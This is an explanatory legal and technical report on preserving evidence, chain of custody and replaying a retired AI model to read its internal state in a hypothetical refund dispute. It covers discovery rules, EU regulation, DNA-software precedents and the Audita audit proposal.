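If the host or developer isn't a party to the lawsuit, the customer would need a subpoena under Rule 45. When a subpoena would disclose a trade secret, the court can cancel it, or allow it on conditions if she shows a substantial need that she can't otherwise meet without undue hardship. She could argue that nobody else has the weights and that the model's state when it wrote "refundable" matters to her claim. The relevance of the model's state might be difficult to show, because a court could decide from the text alone whether the travel company misled her. A court also weighs the cost of discovery against the amount at stake. A single booking fee would rarely justify an expensive replay, though thousands of customers with the same complaint would have a much better argument.

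The News Plaintiffs' account of inspecting OpenAI's training data suggests how an inspection can go wrong. OpenAI set up a secure room in San Francisco and supplied the laptops. The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had stopped searches in progress. OpenAI's engineers later erased the programs and search results on one of the plaintiffs' virtual machines. The plaintiffs then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

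The refund expert should therefore get a written protocol before travelling. It should specify the engine, the probe software and who may stop a run, and require the host to save every result to storage that both sides can check. A separate copy of the token ids and activations would prevent one mistaken deletion from ending the examination.

No reported decision from 2026 appears to have ordered a developer to produce a retired model's weights or to restore a retired model so an opponent could test it. An expert who asked for either would rely on general discovery rules and cases about other kinds of software. Anthropic's voluntary promise to preserve weights gives the customer no right to use them.

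### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act requires logging for what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. A chatbot that answers questions about booking fees would normally fall outside this category, but the requirement would apply if the same language model were part of a system that ranked job applicants.

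| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems, through their providers | The system can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Organisations that use the systems | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
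| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents, and inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause |

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. It sets a more specific minimum for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the input that produced a match. The article doesn't require token ids, weights or activations, so a provider could comply with a log that was useful to a regulator but couldn't support a replay.

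The minimum retention period might also be too short. In the refund dispute, where the expert arrives after eight months, a provider could have deleted its logs two months earlier, unless the system's purpose or another law required a longer period.

Article 73 comes closer to protecting the model itself. A serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A lost booking fee would not qualify. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model or replacing an adapter could plausibly count as such an alteration if done as part of the investigation. The article doesn't forbid the change outright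 or require the provider to save a copy first.

These rules were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

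The Act gives authorities more access than it gives opponents in a lawsuit. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority can demand a high-risk system's source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. The refund customer has no equivalent right under the Act.

### Disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could help people injured by AI get evidence from manufacturers. It expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems in that category. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

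Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a national court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. This covers archived weights and saved logs, but not activations that the engine has overwritten. The recitals extend disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying available evidence. A claimant could argue that this includes a replay, although running a model again goes further than compiling existing records.

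Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, which gives the defendant a strong reason to cooperate. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the point is at least likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals give the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. The defendant can rebut either presumption, and an activation reading could be part of that rebuttal.

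A claimant may therefore be able to win without a reading of the model's internal state. But the refund customer couldn't use the directive to recover her fee, because it covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. The directive could apply if an assistant gave wrong instructions for a medical device and someone was hurt. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with rules on evidence for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

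### A preservation request for the refund case

The New York Times sent OpenAI a preservation letter in January 2024, less than a month after it sued. The letter covered broad categories, including user requests, traffic and all output from the models. More than two years later, the two sides were still fighting over what OpenAI had kept. The refund customer knows which conversation is in dispute, so she can make a much narrower request, which is harder to resist as disproportionate.

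She should send it to the travel company, the host and the model's developer separately, as soon as the dispute begins. It should identify the conversation by its date, time and any request number, and ask the recipients to preserve:

- the exact token ids of the full prompt and answer, without redactions, including system instructions, retrieved passages and hidden reasoning;
- the original output and any change a filter made to it, along with the sampling settings, seed and log probabilities;
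- the weights and any adapter that produced the answer, in the number format the service used, and their hashes;
- the tokenizer, chat template, engine image, cache format, parallelism settings and GPU type;
- records of which server, model and, where relevant, experts handled the request, with a list of known faults from that period;
- any steering vectors or logit rules in force at the time;
- any activations, probe scores, fingerprints or hashes that the service saved.

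The request should also ask the host to replay the conversation straight away, while the deployment is still running, and save the activations from every layer. The host may decline, since a duty to preserve evidence doesn't clearly include a duty to create it. But if it declines, it would have more reason to keep the weights and the engine for a later replay.

Finally, the customer should ask the host to name someone who can explain its records. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. A field labelled only with a number might identify the adapter used for the refund answer, and the expert would need someone at the host to explain that.

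## What chain of custody would a reconstructed model state need?

If the companies comply with the customer's preservation request, the expert will receive weights, logs and software that several people have handled since the conversation. A chain of custody documents who held each item, when, and what they did to it. No published standard appears to cover reconstructed activations, so a protocol for the refund case has to adapt general rules on digital evidence, expert testimony and re-enactments.

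### Standards for AI logs and digital evidence

The closest AI standard is ISO/IEC 24970. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, and is in the final steps before publication. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, is further behind, with publication planned for May 30, 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links both documents to the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. The European draft's topics include how to choose the events to log and how to monitor a system after its release, according to the German engineering association VDE. A log of this kind could show that a particular model answered the customer at a particular time. Judging by their stated scope, neither standard covers recomputing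 what happened inside the model.

ISO/IEC 27037, the general standard for digital evidence, was published in 2012 and gives guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving data such as the contents of a seized laptop. The custody record should give each item a unique identifier and show who accessed it, when, where and why. If someone had to change the item, the record should name that person and justify the change.

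ISO/IEC 27037 also distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. A procedure is repeatable if the same tools give the same result under the same conditions, and reproducible if different tools or conditions also give that result. In the refund case, a second run on the host's server would test repeatability, and a run by the opposing expert on another machine would test reproducibility. The two experts would first have to agree on how much the activations could differ, since different machines rarely produce identical ones.

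### Authentic records and reliable results

American courts treat the authenticity of a record and the reliability of an expert's conclusion as separate questions. The refund expert can use different provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence for different parts of the file.

| Rule | What a party must show | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | A process or system produces an accurate result | An engineer explains how the service logged conversations |
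| 902(13) | The same, through a qualified person's written certificate | The host certifies its server log without sending a witness |
| 902(14) | A certified process, such as comparing hashes, identifies the data as a true copy | The host certifies copies of the weights, logs and engine |
| 702 | An expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied | The expert explains the replay and the probe's score |

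A matching hash can overcome an authenticity objection to a copy of the weights, but it doesn't make the probe's score admissible. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) leaves the other side free to argue that the information is unreliable. The standard for authenticity is also much lower than the one for reliability, since the party offering the item only needs enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability by requiring an "accurate result."

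### Why a replay is a new experiment

An expert can compare copied weights with the originals, but usually can't do this for replayed activations because nobody saved the first set. The expert instead produces new activations by running preserved inputs through preserved software, much as an engineer might crash a similar car to learn how an accident happened.

The tokens and weights fully determine the activations only on a fully deterministic service. The host of such a service could fairly compare a replay to opening a compressed photograph. On an ordinary service, the rounding differs between the original run and the replay, and the expert may also have had to rebuild part of the prompt or guess a setting. Calling the result a copy would hide those choices from the court.

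American courts generally admit a re-enactment only if its conditions were substantially similar to those of the original event, and they often leave minor differences for the jury to weigh. In Fusco v. General Motors (1993), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude the company's filmed test drives from a trial about a crash. The court explained that a staged event that looks like the real one can mislead jurors, because they may not appreciate how small changes in the conditions can alter the outcome.

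This concern applies strongly to a replay, because the refund conversation would look the same on screen with or without a hidden line in the instructions, while the activations could differ greatly. But the expert can measure the effect of many differences, which is hard to do with a car crash. For example, the expert can vary the batch size and show that the probe's score moves by 0.05. The similarity test should focus on conditions that affect the activations, such as the tokens and weights, and can ignore the temperature setting.

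Courts are more lenient with demonstrations of a general principle. If only a full-precision parent of the deployed model survived, the expert might use it to show how a system prompt can influence a model's internal state, but would have to avoid presenting the result as the deployed model's state when it answered this customer.

Treating the replay as an experiment means its inputs need an unbroken chain of custody, because a mistake in them changes the experiment. It also means the expert has to validate and disclose the procedure, because the court can't check the result against an original.

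### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to some AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released a version for public comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics argued the rule might cover routine evidence such as location data, or force poorer litigants to hire expensive experts.

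In May 2026, the committee revised the rule but didn't release the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that expert panellists at an October 15 hearing had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

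The rule would matter most if someone tried to submit the probe's score as a computer printout, since an expert who testifies about a replay already has to satisfy Rule 702. Even so, the committee's draft note contains a useful list of questions for a judge. Furman reports that these cover what records a system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. They also cover whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. Under the draft note, courts should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result, although validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome the problem.

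### What happened with DNA software

Courts have spent years on similar questions about probabilistic genotyping software, which analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how much more likely the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unknown person had. Leading programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele use random simulation, so repeated runs on the same data can give slightly different results. As with a replay, the result depends on software that the other side may not be able to inspect.

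Validation by the program's developer may not be enough. In 2016, a New York judge excluded STRmix results from the murder trial of Oral Nicholas Hillary because the laboratory that processed the DNA hadn't done its own validation. The refund expert could face the same objection if a study had validated a probe in research software and the expert then used it with the host's engine.

Version records matter because even validated programs can contain mistakes. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault in STRmix had affected results in 60 cases. Investigators could identify those cases only if they knew which version had produced each result. A replay report therefore needs to identify the exact engine and probe code, so that it can be found if either turns out to have a fault.

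Courts have disagreed about whether the defence must receive a program's source code. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to give a murder defendant access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. A year later, in People v. Wakefield, New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele even though the defence had not received the code. Inspecting code can find problems that published tests miss. A defence expert who read the code of FST, a program New York City developed, found an undisclosed function that could drop some data from the calculation.

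A DNA laboratory can test its software on mixtures from known contributors, and the refund expert can likewise test the probe on statements known to be true or false. But the expert normally has no original activations to check the replay against. Recordings or fingerprints of the activations, made at the time of the conversation, would allow that check.

### Securing the inputs

The custody record starts with the hold notice. The travel company, the host and the developer each name a person responsible for the evidence and state when they stopped routine deletion. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that organisations also keep the history of emergency fixes and of feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on for some users. The travel company should hand over this history for the day of the conversation, because a flag could have given the customer different refund instructions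 from those in the main file.

Next, each company computes a SHA-256 hash of every item it holds, including the weights, any adapter, the original logs and the container image with the serving engine. Hashing is quick, since a computer reading one gigabyte per second would need less than three minutes to read the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example. The container image usually leaves out the GPU driver and firmware, so the host has to record their versions separately.

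The companies list the files' hashes in a manifest, and both sides sign it. A neutral custodian keeps one sealed copy of the files, and the experts work from another. If someone changes the working copy, its hash will no longer match the manifest, and the experts can go back to the sealed copy.

The custody log needs protection too. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one:

h(n) = SHA-256(h(n − 1), entry n)

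If someone altered the third entry, its hash and every later hash would change. Each side can detect this by keeping only the latest hash.

### Fixing the test before reading the answer

The order of the next steps matters because either side could use early information to influence the result. The host should deposit the weights before it learns which probe the expert will use, so it can't alter the model to fool that probe. The expert then trains or checks the probe on labelled statements unrelated to the dispute, and chooses the layer, token position and threshold. The expert reads the activations behind "refundable" only after fixing these choices.

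Without this rule, an expert could try many probes and report the most convenient result. Suppose 20 unrelated probes each have a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the model represented the fee as non-refundable. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To prove that the choice came first, the expert can give the custodian a hash of the probe file, the threshold and the analysis script. The hashed package should include a long random string so that nobody can guess a simple threshold and check the guess against the hash.

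An expert may have to disclose even discarded attempts. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group in May 2026 to produce the AI prompts its expert had used to select documents. The judge called the expert's methodology "fair ground for discovery", according to Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts*. The order was still on hold in December, pending the district judge's review (Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026)). The refund expert should keep all rejected probes and failed replays, because a court could treat them the same way.

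The expert then tests the whole procedure on undisputed answers the assistant gave in the same period. The opposing side or a random draw should select these answers, so that neither the host nor the expert can choose easy examples. The replays should give the recorded words plausible probabilities and match any log probabilities the service saved. Both sides should agree in advance what counts as a pass. If the replays fail, the experts look for a cause, such as the wrong chat template, before anyone replays the refund answer.

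These tests also show how stable the probe's verdicts are on this service. If the expert replays 300 answers under several configurations and no verdict changes, the expert can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate of change is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That claim covers only the configurations tested and answers similar to the sample. The court would need to restrict access to other customers' conversations because they contain private information. The parties could instead use the travel company's own test chats, if it had made enough of them at the time.

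### Running the replay with both sides present

On the day of the replay, both experts check the hashes and start a script they have already approved. The script feeds in the recorded prompt and answer under each agreed configuration, then saves the activations and scores. Nobody changes the settings after seeing the first score. If the server crashes, the experts record the crash and restart the script without deleting the partial results. They hash the complete output before either side takes a copy.

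The report gives the score from every run, the spread of the scores and their distance from the threshold. The opposing expert then repeats the analysis from the sealed files, preferably before seeing the first expert's scores. On the same type of GPU with deterministic software, the two sets of activations should match exactly. If they don't, the experts may be using different files or settings. The opposing expert can also add configurations that the first expert left out, which the report should mark as later additions.

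The developer may refuse to let the weights leave its building. The simplest solution is to run the replay on a disconnected server that the developer owns, with both experts watching and a court order protecting what they see. This keeps the model secret, but the developer controls the machine and could have modified it. A neutral laboratory is more independent, if the developer will deliver an encrypted copy of the weights and can confirm afterwards that the copy was deleted. Trusted hardware is another option. If the parties can't agree, a federal court can appoint its own expert under Rule 706.

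In each arrangement, the experts need to inspect the code that extracts the activations and calculates the score. Once the developer's own files are in custody, the developer should receive the same access to the probe, because it can't answer an unfavourable score without knowing how the expert obtained it.

### Starting custody during the conversation

The refund protocol described so far starts after the complaint. *Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026), a proposal for systems in which AI agents instruct one another, starts recording while the agents are working. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, a recorder combines the messages' hashes in a Merkle tree, signs the result and links it to the previous one. The operator, vendor, insurer and regulator can all hold the same signed hash, so none of them can rewrite the messages later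 without being detected.

Suppose the refund assistant used one agent to find the policy and another to write the reply. If the second agent wrote that the booking fee was refundable, the record would show whether the message it cited contained the correct terms ("The booking fee is non-refundable") or an outdated policy.

*Audita* then tests what caused the harm. It changes or removes a message, runs the later steps again and checks whether the bad outcome becomes less likely. For example, if the assistant makes the false claim in 40 of 100 runs with the outdated policy and 5 of 100 without it, removing the policy lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 25 to 45 points. *Audita* also grades responsibility with the formula

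responsibility = 1 / (messages that must change + messages held fixed)

If two agents each sent a message that would have caused the false claim on its own, both messages would have to change to prevent the claim, and each agent would get a grade of 1/2.

These replays are exact only if the system uses fixed weights, fixed software and recorded random seeds, and the replay server runs one job at a time while otherwise idle. Du and Chen write that processing jobs together can break bitwise matching even in batch-invariant modes, which is more cautious than Thinking Machines Lab's result with batch-invariant kernels. The refund expert doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because running a few replays one at a time takes few resources. For commercial services that don't meet these conditions, *Audita* offers only statistical support from repeated runs.

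In tests on teams of language models solving school maths problems, *Audita* assigned responsibility with about a third of the error of a standard method that asks a model to judge. It also recovered the planted responsibility exactly on CulpaBench, a set of incidents based on public records of robot accidents, and forged records didn't change its verdict. These results are encouraging, but Du and Chen created CulpaBench themselves, and real disputes don't come with a known answer to check against.

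*Audita* examines messages and outcomes, not activations. It could give the refund expert a trustworthy record of what each agent received, which the expert could then replay to read the model's state. It assumes that nobody steals the signing keys and that agents influence one another only through the recorded messages. If the host added a steering vector inside the model, the signed messages would not record it.

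Companies can already sign model files. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. It hashes every file in a model and signs the list, so a checker can detect a changed, missing or added file. One signing option also records the signature in a public log, which makes it hard for the developer to backdate it. A signature made before the refund conversation would be as useful as a published weight hash. With either, the host would still have to show that it used those weights for this customer.

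### Three ways the evidence could still be wrong

#### Someone edited the logs before hashing

Suppose the assistant's instructions had included the sentence "Reassure customers that fees are refundable", and the travel company deleted it before anyone hashed the file. Every later copy would match the edited file. The replay would omit the instruction that caused the false answer, and the model would appear to have invented the claim.

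The expert needs a record that the travel company didn't control. The host may have a copy of the prompt, or at least a count of the tokens it charged for. If the bill shows 3,000 input tokens and the saved prompt contains 2,991, about one short sentence is missing. This check is easy, but it wouldn't catch an edit that kept the same number of tokens. The expert would also need to know whether the host charges for text it adds itself.

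Signing each message at the time would protect the record better, although a company can also sign a false record. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes probably wouldn't help, because it covers evidence fabricated by generative AI and this employee used a text editor. If no independent record survives, the expert can only report what the model represented when given the saved text, and should say that nobody could confirm the text was complete.

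#### The system prompt is missing

Sinha warns that an apparent signal in the activations may be an artefact of the reconstruction if the replayed prompt differs from the original. An expert can check for this using the undisputed answers. Suppose three of them mention a €25 cancellation charge that appears only in the travel company's instructions. If "25" has a probability of 0.90 with the instructions and 0.01 without them, each answer is 90 times as likely with them. If the three answers are independent, together they are 90³, or 729,000, times as likely with the instructions as without them.

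This would be strong evidence that the assistant normally received those instructions. It wouldn't show that this customer's request included them, because a software fault or a test version could have affected her alone. The expert should therefore replay the refund answer with every known version of the instructions and with none. If the probe's score is −1.0 with the refund terms and 0.6 without them, the verdict depends on whether her request included those terms, and the expert shouldn't give one. If every replay scores close to −1.0, the missing prompt matters much less.

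#### Only the accused party can supply the weights

If the customer sues the host and only the host has the weights, the custody record can prove that nobody changed the file after the host handed it over, but not that the host handed over the right file. The host could have supplied a newer model by mistake, or fine-tuned the old one to change its internal state on questions about fees.

A hash that the host or developer published before the dispute would largely solve this problem. When the host and developer are separate companies, the expert should ask each for a hash and compare the two hashes. For an open-weight model, the expert can download a public copy and compare it with the host's version.

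Without an earlier hash or a second copy, the expert has to rely on answers that the host didn't select. The travel company may have thousands in its own logs. If the supplied model gives those answers much lower probabilities than expected, it is probably the wrong model. This test should expose an accidental substitution, but a change that affects only refund questions might pass. The expert should include undisputed answers about fees in the sample, although a careful opponent could have prepared for those too.

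Finalizing the probe after the host has deposited the weights makes deliberate tampering harder, but not impossible. The expert's report should state that the reading applies to the supplied weights and that their link to the refund conversation depends on the host's account.
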